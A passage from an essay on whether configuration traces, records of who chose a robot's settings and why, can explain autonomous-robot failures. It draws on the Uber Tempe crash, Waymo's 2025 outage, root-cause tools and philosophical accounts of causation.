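| Energy, real Husky | 64.43 | 26.57 | 12.43 |
| Mission success, simulated Husky | 11.77 | 11.22 | 8.01 |
| Mission success, real Husky | 2.46 | 2.17 | 1.60 |

The order is as predicted, although the first two ranks are close for mission success. However, the check was biased towards the top rank. The researchers varied one top-rank setting up to 2, although its listed range was 0.01 to 0.05, while they kept the rank 3 settings for energy within their listed ranges. Raising a setting to forty times its listed maximum would probably cause more variation whatever its rank.

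A second test used 20 known faults, each with two to four root causes. CARE identified root causes with 95 per cent accuracy on Husky. The researchers then applied the graph learned from the simulated Husky to a real TurtleBot 3, a much smaller robot. Accuracy was 8 per cent lower, precision 4 per cent lower and recall 6 per cent lower. Precision is the share of blamed settings that were real causes, and recall is the share of real causes CARE found. Applying CARE to the TurtleBot took about 8 to 12 hours.

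Across both robots, CARE was 27 per cent more accurate than Cooperative Bug Isolation, an older method that relies on correlations. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 24 per cent higher. Accuracy can be high even when a method finds no causes, because it also counts the settings correctly left out. If 3 of 30 settings caused a fault, a method that identified none would be 90 per cent accurate. The number of settings wrongly identified as causes is a more useful measure. CARE had 13 and the older method had 116, so an engineer using CARE would waste far less time on false leads.

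CARE has two main limits when used to explain one decision. First, it finds settings that tend to cause faults, which may not include the setting that mattered on a particular night. In the invented log, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 would prevent only 7 crossings on red in 1,000, but it would have blocked the crossing under investigation. Second, the experiments tested the settings of conventional navigation software. Some settings of a learned policy, such as its reward, can't be varied 400 times without retraining the policy each time. Hossen and colleagues also warn that unmeasured common causes or unrepresentative data can produce false root causes.

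CARE is therefore most useful before the third step of the procedure, for deciding which settings to rerun first.

The later paper *CURE* (2024) uses causal effects to tune the settings of the Husky and TurtleBot 3 robots. *Robot Pouring* (2025) is closer to explaining single events, because it applies a probabilistic form of actual causation to spills and to the choice of other action parameters.

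*Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (2026) diagnoses individual plans that a robot has rejected. For each parameter x of the plan, it calculates

ρ = ∫ pᵈᵒ(x) dx, from just below the observed value to just above it,

where pᵈᵒ is the distribution that the causal model gives for that parameter. The parameter with the lowest ρ becomes the "primary cause", and the program recommends a better range for it. If ρ is zero for every parameter, the program offers no correction because the plan lies outside its training data. The diagnosis is quick, as it needs no new simulation, but an unusual value need not be the one that made the difference. A threshold of 0.70 might be entirely ordinary and still have allowed the crossing.

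*From Concepts to Actual Causes* argues that explaining an incident requires a claim about that specific incident, while tools for inspecting networks mostly produce general claims. But it looks for the explanation in the policy's internal components, not in its settings. There still seems to be no established tool that starts from one decision by a learned policy and searches for the configuration choices behind it.

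### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the system's settings in unusual detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). These settings are also easier to see than those of a robot whose network does everything, because the car followed fixed design rules once it had classified an object.

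The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 350 feet (107 metres). It then classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rule then suppressed braking for one second. After that, the car sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown, and it hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

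| Setting | Who chose it, and the stated reason | Evidence about an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Discard an object's history when its classification changes | Uber, in a system still under development | Later Uber software avoided the crash in a simulation |
| No expectation that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks | Uber, in the same design | The same simulation |
| Suppress emergency braking for one second | Uber, to avoid extreme manoeuvres after false alarms | No separate rerun |
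| Brake hard only if this would prevent the collision | Uber, as part of the emergency design | No separate rerun |
| Turn off Volvo's emergency braking | Uber, with Volvo's cooperation, because the radars could interfere and the brakes could receive conflicting commands | Volvo's simulation avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations |
| One operator in the car instead of two | Uber, to run more cars after a tablet had simplified the work | None |

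Volvo's simulation comes closest to rerunning the crash with one setting changed. Its engineers varied the woman's walking speed and direction. In 17 of the 20 runs, the car slowed enough for her to get out of its way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the braking system's upper limit for pedestrians. Volvo also had an interest in the result. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, independently repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

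Uber ran its simulation with its September 2018 software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking in time. That version had several changes: it kept the history of reclassified objects, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and handled emergencies differently. The simulation shows that some combination of the changes would have prevented the crash, but not which were necessary.

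Rough arithmetic from the NTSB's figures shows why combinations of settings matter. When the car recognised the emergency, it was about 22 metres from the point of impact and moving at 43 mph. Uber had limited both the car's deceleration, to 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly that deceleration could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed.

| Settings changed | Approximate result |
|---|---|
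| One-second suppression removed | Alert and gentle slowdown start a second earlier |
| Also allowed to brake hard when it can't prevent the crash | Impact at 30 to 35 mph |
| Braking also allowed to build up four times as fast | Impact at about 22 mph |

The last change would have had no effect without the first two, because the car would still not have braked hard. An investigator who tested only that change would have dismissed it. Uber made all three changes after the crash.

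The drawbacks these alternatives would have had in March 2018 are harder to judge. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Unnecessary sudden braking may be a bigger problem at 45 mph. The evidence about Volvo's braking system is better. Uber's engineers later changed the frequency of their radars and worked with Volvo to decide which system should have priority. The two systems had been running together since December 2018, so engineering work could evidently remove the obstacle.

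The second step of the procedure also involves finding out what people knew. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's training prepared them for this. The company therefore expected its operators to deal with such crossings, although it had not designed the software to account for them.

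The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, and it treated most of the software settings as increasing the risk. This fits the distinction between what set off an event and what enabled it, but which factor made the difference also depends on what the trip is compared with. Her distraction made the difference relative to a trip under an attentive operator, while the deactivated brakes probably did relative to the same trip in an ordinary Volvo.

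### San Francisco, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across a large area. In *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Roy (2025) describes Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights.

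The outage set off the problem, but a configuration choice helped determine how the cars reacted. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. It also occasionally "request[s] a confirmation check", according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The check's stated purpose is to make sure the car makes the safest choice. Roy also reports that Waymo set up the confirmation process during early deployment and was refining it to match its current scale.

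That last remark suggests that the difficulty was the number of requests. Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals. If the cars had asked for a check at one signal in twenty, an invented rate, they would have sent 350 requests. At that rate, they would have sent one on an ordinary day with 20 dark signals. Whoever answers the requests can easily handle one, but 350 within a few hours could leave cars waiting in the road.

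In this case, rerunning a single car's decision is not enough to judge the setting. Without the confirmation check, a stopped car would probably have driven on. That result correctly identifies the setting, but it makes the check look like a mistake, when it may have been sensible caution for that car alone. The harm came from many cars stopping at about the same time. To estimate how much harm the setting caused, an investigator would have to rerun the whole fleet during the outage, including the delay before each car got an answer. Waymo has published no such rerun in the accounts cited here.

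A trace should also record when someone first chose a setting, when someone last reviewed it, and the conditions at that review. A process that suited a small fleet had remained in place as the fleet grew, and this could have happened without anyone making a bad decision.

Waymo's remedy was to send every car more information about regional power outages. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports that this should let the cars cross affected intersections more decisively. Cars that request help less often will also make more decisions on their own at intersections without working lights. The update could therefore reduce congestion but increase the risk of a collision, and comparing the two effects would require data from later outages.

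### Recording choices when people make them

In the Tempe case, investigators had to use interviews, company documents and meetings to reconstruct who chose the settings and why. Much of this evidence came from Uber after the crash, when the company had reason to present its choices favorably. It would be better to record the reasons when the settings are chosen.

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, proposed a general form for such records. Provenance is information about where data came from and what happened to it. Decision provenance extends this to the chain of inputs, decisions and effects that runs through a system, both while people design it and while it operates. For the invented robot, it might consist of linked entries like these:

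- **From the design stage:** the threshold of 0.70, the team that approved it, the date, the trial results that they used, and their reason for rejecting 0.75.
- **From the night of the crossing:** the signal reading, the camera image behind it, the version of the weights, and the version of the settings file that contained the threshold.

An investigator can follow the links back from the crossing to the trials, or forwards from the threshold to find every other robot that uses it and every decision it has affected.

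Singh and colleagues focused mainly on systems that several organisations run together. Information about where data came from tends to be lost when the data passes between organisations, which makes it difficult to tell what went wrong and who was responsible. Robots often have this problem. The invented robot's calibration came from a camera supplier, and the decision to turn off Volvo's brakes involved two companies. If each company keeps only its own records, neither may have recorded the reason for a setting that depends on both.

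*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) shows how engineers can build such a system. The engineers first work out which explanations people will need. The application's logs are then used to build a graph that links each decision to the data, people and organisations involved, and a program queries the graph to fill in prepared sentences. In the two test cases, credit card applications and school places, development took as little as two hours per sentence. A robot that makes many decisions per second would produce far more data, but it could reduce this by storing each version of its settings once and linking each decision to the version used.

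Such a graph shows which settings fed into a decision, but the invented robot used the threshold for every crossing, including all the correct ones. The investigator still has to rerun the decision to learn whether the threshold mattered on a given night. The graph also omits any option that nobody considered, such as the minimum signal reading, so someone has to think of that option before it can be tested.

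## Whether a configuration trace can stand in for a causal account

A full causal account would explain what in the scene affected the decision, how the network turned it into an action, and why training had made the network respond that way. For a network with millions of weights, nobody may be able to complete one. A configuration trace takes far less work, so a company might reasonably want to stop there. The argument for stopping has four premises:

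1. Most people who ask why a robot did something want to prevent a repeat, find out who is responsible, or obtain redress.
2. Configuration choices are on record, and identifiable people made them.
3. An investigator can test whether a different choice would have blocked the decision.
4. The results serve those purposes even if nobody can explain the network.

Each premise of this argument has weaknesses that matter more for some purposes than for others. The argument still looks convincing for the invented robot at the crossing. An engineer who knows that any threshold above 0.73 would have kept the robot at the kerb can raise the threshold without knowing why a red light produced a reading of 0.55.

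### What people want from an answer

After the Tallinn collision, most of the people involved had practical questions. Starship's engineers needed to know what to change, and the insurers had to work out what each party should have done.

Other people want an explanation for its own sake, and some definitions of accountability entitle them to one even if it would prevent nothing. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka, 2021) compares several of these definitions. In Lindberg's, another party may require someone who holds power over an area to explain and justify their decisions, and may punish them for refusing. In Bovens's, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The forum may be one person, an organisation or the general public.

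A company could partly meet this duty with a trace. It could explain that it set the threshold at 0.70 because its robots waited too long at 0.75. That would justify the company's conduct, but an injured person would still not know what the robot responded to that night.

Knobe and Malle draw a similar distinction for human actions. If Jessie punishes her son, "because he broke the window" gives her reason, while "because she is a tyrant" gives a factor in the history of that reason. Jessie would never have thought, "I am a tyrant, therefore I should punish my son." In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich list enabling factors as another way people explain intentional behaviour, alongside reasons and their history.

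Whether a robot has reasons is debatable, but its inputs are the nearest equivalent. The hypothetical robot crossed because the signal looked green enough and the road looked empty. The recordings it learned from are part of the decision's history, and the threshold was an enabling factor. A configuration trace consists mostly of history and enabling factors, so it doesn't give a reason to someone who is entitled to one.

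The first premise may still be true, since it is only about what most people want. But that doesn't justify withholding an explanation from the people who want one.

### Who chose, and who kept the record

The second premise has support from Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021), who want the whole process around a system to be open to review. In *Towards an accountable Internet of Things*, they call this reviewability. Companies would keep technical and organisational records of how they designed, deployed and operated a system, so that an auditor, regulator or user could examine it as a whole. The records would cover who was involved, which data they chose to process, how they trained and tested any models, and which other systems they connected to.

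They point out that the law often requires this kind of information rather than an account of a system's inner workings. A court or regulator may need to know which organisation did what. Researchers disagree about how much it helps to publish code and models, but even a very simple record can narrow an investigation. If it shows that one company's robot used another company's image-recognition service and passed the result to a third company's planner, an investigator knows which three companies to approach.

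However, Norval and colleagues expect such records to lead investigators to examine particular components more closely, including their inner workings. Reviewability therefore supports using the trace as a first step more than as a replacement for a causal account.

They also explain that records are often missing because information is lost between organisations and a developer usually can't see inside the systems that others operate. The second premise is therefore true only if people arranged for the records beforehand, perhaps in their contracts.

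The records also have to name people. Kacianka describes a management tool called RACI, a table of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Several people can share responsibility for carrying out a task, but only one person can be accountable for it. The invented robot's trace attributes the threshold to "the navigation team". With a RACI table from the time of the trials, an investigator could identify the person accountable for it.

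Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, argue that for an automatic and deterministic system the blame lies with whoever built or operated it, so ordinary debugging is enough. A learned policy with fixed weights may well be deterministic, but its weights came from training, and some of the resulting behaviour was not chosen by any one person. A configuration trace can still identify who was responsible for the method, the data and the decision to release the trained policy.

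### Oxygen, gravity and the threshold

A common objection to citing enabling conditions is that every event has too many of them. A fire needs oxygen and a plane crash needs gravity, but reporting either would be useless in an investigation.

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, explains why logic alone doesn't remove them. Experts find that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit wasn't sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. Nor was it necessary, because an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too. It was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient, while other sets could have had the same result. Mackie calls this an INUS condition, after the first letters of "insufficient", "necessary", "unnecessary" and "sufficient". In his notation, A is an INUS condition of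 P if

(A and X) or Y

is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the other conditions in the set, and Y for all the other ways in which P could come about.

On this definition, the robot's misreading of the signal and its threshold are equally causes of its crossing. A reading of 0.55, an empty road and a threshold no higher than 0.73 were together enough for it to cross. Other combinations would also be enough. With a threshold of 0.60, for example, the robot would cross a busy road on a perfect green.

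Mackie separates them with what he calls a causal field, the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. Suppose a man exposed to radiation develops skin cancer. The radiation may explain why he has cancer now and didn't before, but it can't explain why he has it when other men with the same exposure don't.

One possible field is all the nights on which the robot has met a red light. The threshold was 0.70 on all of them, so it can't explain why the robot crossed on this night. Another field is all the ways a competent company might have set up a robot for the same scene. Every case in that field includes the misread signal, and the threshold makes the difference. We can use a trace to answer questions about the second field. Mackie adds that it is largely arbitrary whether one treats a feature as part of the field or as a possible cause, but nobody can do both at once.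 A company that cites the threshold when asked why the robot crossed that night is therefore answering a different question.

His account also supports the fourth premise. Someone can know that A caused P without being able to list everything in X and Y, just as the fire experts can be right about the short circuit without listing every other condition. An investigator can likewise establish that the threshold allowed the crossing without describing everything that happened in the network.

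### When people call a condition a cause

In *Causes versus enabling conditions*, Cheng and Novick (1991) compare several psychological accounts of how people tell the two apart. In one, the distinction depends on what the listener already knows. An adult who asks about a plane crash knows about gravity, so only the broken component is informative, but a child who asks why things fall may need to hear about gravity. In another, from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, the distinction depends on what is normal. People don't usually call oxygen the cause of a fire, but they might if the fire happened in a laboratory that takes precautions to exclude it.

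Cheng and Novick's own account uses the difference between an effect's probability when a possible cause is present and when it is absent, within a set of events that the context implies. Suppose robots with a threshold of 0.70 cross at 10 of 100 red lights, and robots with a threshold of 0.75 cross at 3 of 100. The difference within this set is 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07. If the set contains only robots with a threshold of 0.70, the difference can't be calculated, and the threshold is a condition rather than a cause.

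These accounts differ on the threshold. The table is for a case where the threshold was 0.70 every night, the person asking didn't know this, and good practice would have been 0.75.

| Account | What makes something a cause | Threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | The person asking didn't know about it | Cause |
| Relevance | The person didn't know about it, and it helps to predict this particular event | Condition |
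| Statistical normality | It is unusual | Condition |
| Ideal normality | It departs from how things should be | Cause |
| Cheng and Novick | The effect is more probable with it than without it, within the set | Condition among this robot's nights, cause if some robots use 0.75 |

Whether the trace gives "the cause" depends partly on standards and on the listener, so experiments on the robot can't answer the question. If a regulator required a threshold of 0.75 tomorrow, more people would call 0.70 the cause of later crossings, although the robot would work the same way. Because this makes the word "cause" unreliable, a report is clearer if it states which thresholds would have blocked the crossing and whether the company had reason to know this.

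The objection about oxygen is still much weaker against a trace than against a list of every condition, because a trace includes only things that people could have chosen differently. It leaves out gravity, for example. Hart and Honoré also gave free, deliberate human action a special place in the everyday idea of a cause, which favours configuration choices over other conditions. Even so, navigation software may have hundreds of settings, and the robot will need many of them to move at all. An investigator needs to leave out settings with no reasonable alternative, and should state the standard for what counts as reasonable.

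### Why it happened that night

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. In his example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and the programming are the structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, describes a thermostat that turns on the heating when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the trigger, and the structuring cause is whatever somebody did to connect the thermostat to the heater rather than, say, to the washing machine. The structuring cause contributes to each later effect by having set up a condition that the effect needs.

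In the invented case, the misread signal and the empty road triggered the crossing. The navigation team's choice of 0.70 and the training that produced the weights were structuring causes. A trace therefore covers some of the structuring causes but leaves out the trigger.

Dretske used the distinction to argue that a person's reasons are structuring causes of behaviour. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), many critics thought he had explained why one type of mental state leads to one type of movement, when they wanted to know how it produced a movement on a particular occasion. Similarly, a trace explains why this robot crosses an empty road whenever the reading is 0.50 or more, but not why the reading was 0.55 that night. The same gap would remain in Tallinn, where many of the robots that had previously passed the junction presumably had much the same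 settings.

Ludwig objects that people who ask why somebody acted aren't asking how that person learned to act that way. If someone had existed for only five minutes, we could still explain what they did by giving their reasons. If an engineer copied the weights and settings into a robot built that afternoon, the new robot would cross the same empty road given the same reading. A bystander who asked why would want to know what it had detected, not when somebody approved the threshold.

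One reply is that the log already contains the trigger. If it records a signal reading of 0.55 and an empty road, the investigator can add both to the trace, which then explains why the robot crossed that night and not on nights when it read red lights as 0.20. This works for the invented robot because it has a signal reading to log. Many learned policies have no such number, so the investigator has to find the trigger with counterfactual tests. Even with a logged reading, the investigator has to explain why a red light produced it.

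### When the same settings produce different robots

A trace can also be incomplete because training involves chance. With the same data and settings, another training run might have produced weights of 0.63 and 0.35, and the robot would have waited at the kerb.

This matters little for settings that take effect while the robot is working. The investigator reruns the decision with the weights the robot actually had and changes only the threshold, so other possible weights don't affect the result.

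It matters much more for the reward and the training data, because testing an alternative means retraining the policy. The third premise is too strong for these choices. Comparing retrained policies can show that a higher collision penalty makes a crossing less likely, but not that it would have prevented this one.

Responsibility is easier to deal with. Someone decided that the trained policy was good enough to release, even though no one chose the unlucky weights. If the company never tested it with doubtful signals at empty roads, the trace should record that omission.

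### Blaming whoever set the last parameter

A list of settings and names prompts people to look for someone to blame, and the evidence suggests that they'll assign blame unevenly. Kacianka and colleagues describe experiments in which participants read about a plant lover's two gardeners, who had instructions about which fertiliser to use. One of the two fertilisers would kill the plants. Participants were asked about the effect of the fertiliser, but they mostly attributed the plants' death to the gardener who had broken the instructions. They chose him more often if he had broken them on purpose than if he had done so by accident.

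One interpretation is that people hear a question about causes as a question about blame. Readers of a trace may likewise blame whoever last changed the threshold and overlook the camera calibration that nobody had reviewed.

Investigators may overlook default settings. In an example Cheng and Novick cite from the psychologists Kahneman and Miller, people often explain odd driving by the driver being young, elderly or female, but rarely by the driver being a middle-aged man, because they assume that by default. An investigator could easily overlook a supplier's default calibration in the same way and examine only the settings that somebody changed.

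Kacianka also warns that in complex systems blame tends to fall on individuals, as when a report gives "pilot error" as the cause of an accident that arose from how the crew and the technology worked together.

The trade-off estimates in a trace help limit unfair blame. For example, whether the navigation team should have accepted longer waits at 0.75 depends partly on how many crossings on red it knew about. Investigators should also rerun the decision with alternatives to the oldest settings and the defaults before they look up who set them. This won't remove hindsight bias, because they choose which alternatives to test after learning how the accident happened.

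### A trace already contains causal claims

The third premise creates a problem for the whole argument, because finding out whether another threshold would have blocked the crossing takes a counterfactual test, and the result is a claim about causes. A list of settings without such tests might be an alternative to a causal account, but it would not show which settings mattered.

Kacianka and colleagues argue that an agent can be held accountable only for effects it caused, so they express different definitions of accountability as causal graphs. These graphs represent structural causal models, which contain exogenous variables, whose causes the model leaves unexplained, and endogenous variables, whose values it calculates from other variables.

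They illustrate this with a Roman story. An enemy commander insulted the general Titus Manlius's son, who reacted by fighting a duel against his father's orders. The insults are exogenous, so the model explains how they led to the breach of discipline but not why the enemy made them.

In these terms, a trace and a full causal account are the same kind of model with different boundaries. Both include the hypothetical robot's scoring rule, but they differ in which parts of it they explain.

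| Part of the rule | Configuration trace | Full causal account |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Explained by the trial results and the team's aims | Explained in the same way |
| Signal reading | Taken from the log | Explained by the scene, the camera and the perception network |
| Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Taken from the stored policy | Explained by the data, the reward and chance |

A trace is therefore a partial causal account. It is enough when the answer to someone's question lies inside its boundary. This also helps engineers decide what to record. Kacianka expects such models to show which data a system must log and which it can safely omit, given the form of accountability it has to meet.

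Kacianka and colleagues stress that causal modelling is highly subjective and that any conclusion holds only relative to the model, which depends on the facts that go into it. In their example, the 2018 crash in Tempe, they write that the safety driver was focused on monitoring the system, but the NTSB found that she had been streaming a television show. The graph might look equally convincing with either account, but an investigator using their description would ask why Uber gave the driver a monitoring task that took her eyes off the road, while the more obvious question given the NTSB's finding is how Uber supervised its drivers.

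They also found it hard to say to whom the car was accountable. It might be Uber, the safety driver, a regulator or several of them, and each would judge the crash by a different standard. A regulator might look at road safety, while Uber might care more about its reputation. A company that builds a trace only for its own use may therefore leave out settings that matter to a regulator.

### Where a trace is enough

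A tested trace is usually enough to prevent the same failure under the same conditions. After the collision in Tallinn, Starship routed its robots away from the junction. This prevents another crossing there, whatever the reason for the first, and Starship could do it without understanding the network. Changing a threshold needs more checking because it affects every trip. It may also fix only part of the problem, as a threshold of 0.75 did in the invented log.

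A trace is usually also enough to assign responsibility, if it includes what people knew and what the alternatives would have cost. But the investigator must first establish which component failed. If the light sensor in Tallinn was broken, the questions are about maintenance and inspection, and if the software misread the signal, they are about training and testing. An investigator who started the trace from the wrong component would hold the wrong people responsible. Redress depends less on having a trace or a causal account. The injured bus passengers in Tallinn needed neither to make a claim, though the insurers could use a trace to settle who should pay.

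To predict the next failure, engineers need to know what caused the misreading. If a lit billboard raised the signal reading, they should look for other junctions with lights behind the signal. If a dirty lens raised it, they should inspect lenses across the fleet. The threshold would be the same in either case, so the trace gives no reason to prefer one search to the other. It also doesn't show how high the reading for a red light might go. The minimum reading of 0.8, for example, would not prevent a failure at a junction where the glow pushed the reading to 0.85.

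Engineers could get some warning by writing down the assumptions behind their settings and checking them while the robot works. Cao and colleagues did something similar with a simulated robot that arranged nine blocks on a table. Programs checked whether the assumptions behind the robot's decision-making held, and a statistical model used the results of those checks to estimate its chance of success. At one point the estimate was about 5 per cent, but it would have been 75 per cent if one violated assumption, labelled "setup grippable", had held.

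That is useful to an operator, but the model had learned from only 47 trials, and the researchers tested it on 19. They got the 75 per cent by changing an input to the model, not by making the blocks easier to grip, so it is not evidence that the change would have worked. And the robot could check only the assumptions its designers had thought of. A delivery robot's designers might assume, for example, that red lights always give a reading below 0.50, but checking this would require another way to tell that the light was red.

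A trace is least useful for telling a person why a robot treated them as it did. Imagine a security robot in a shop that follows one woman and ignores the other customers. The trace shows that the robot follows anyone whose suspicion score is above 0.8, that the shop's manager approved this threshold, and that the robot would have left the woman alone if the threshold had been 0.9. All of this could be true, and she could use it in a complaint against the shop. But the same threshold applied to every other customer, so it doesn't explain why the robot picked her. To find out, someone would have to rerun the decision on the robot's images of her and see, for example, whether it would still have followed her without her hood.
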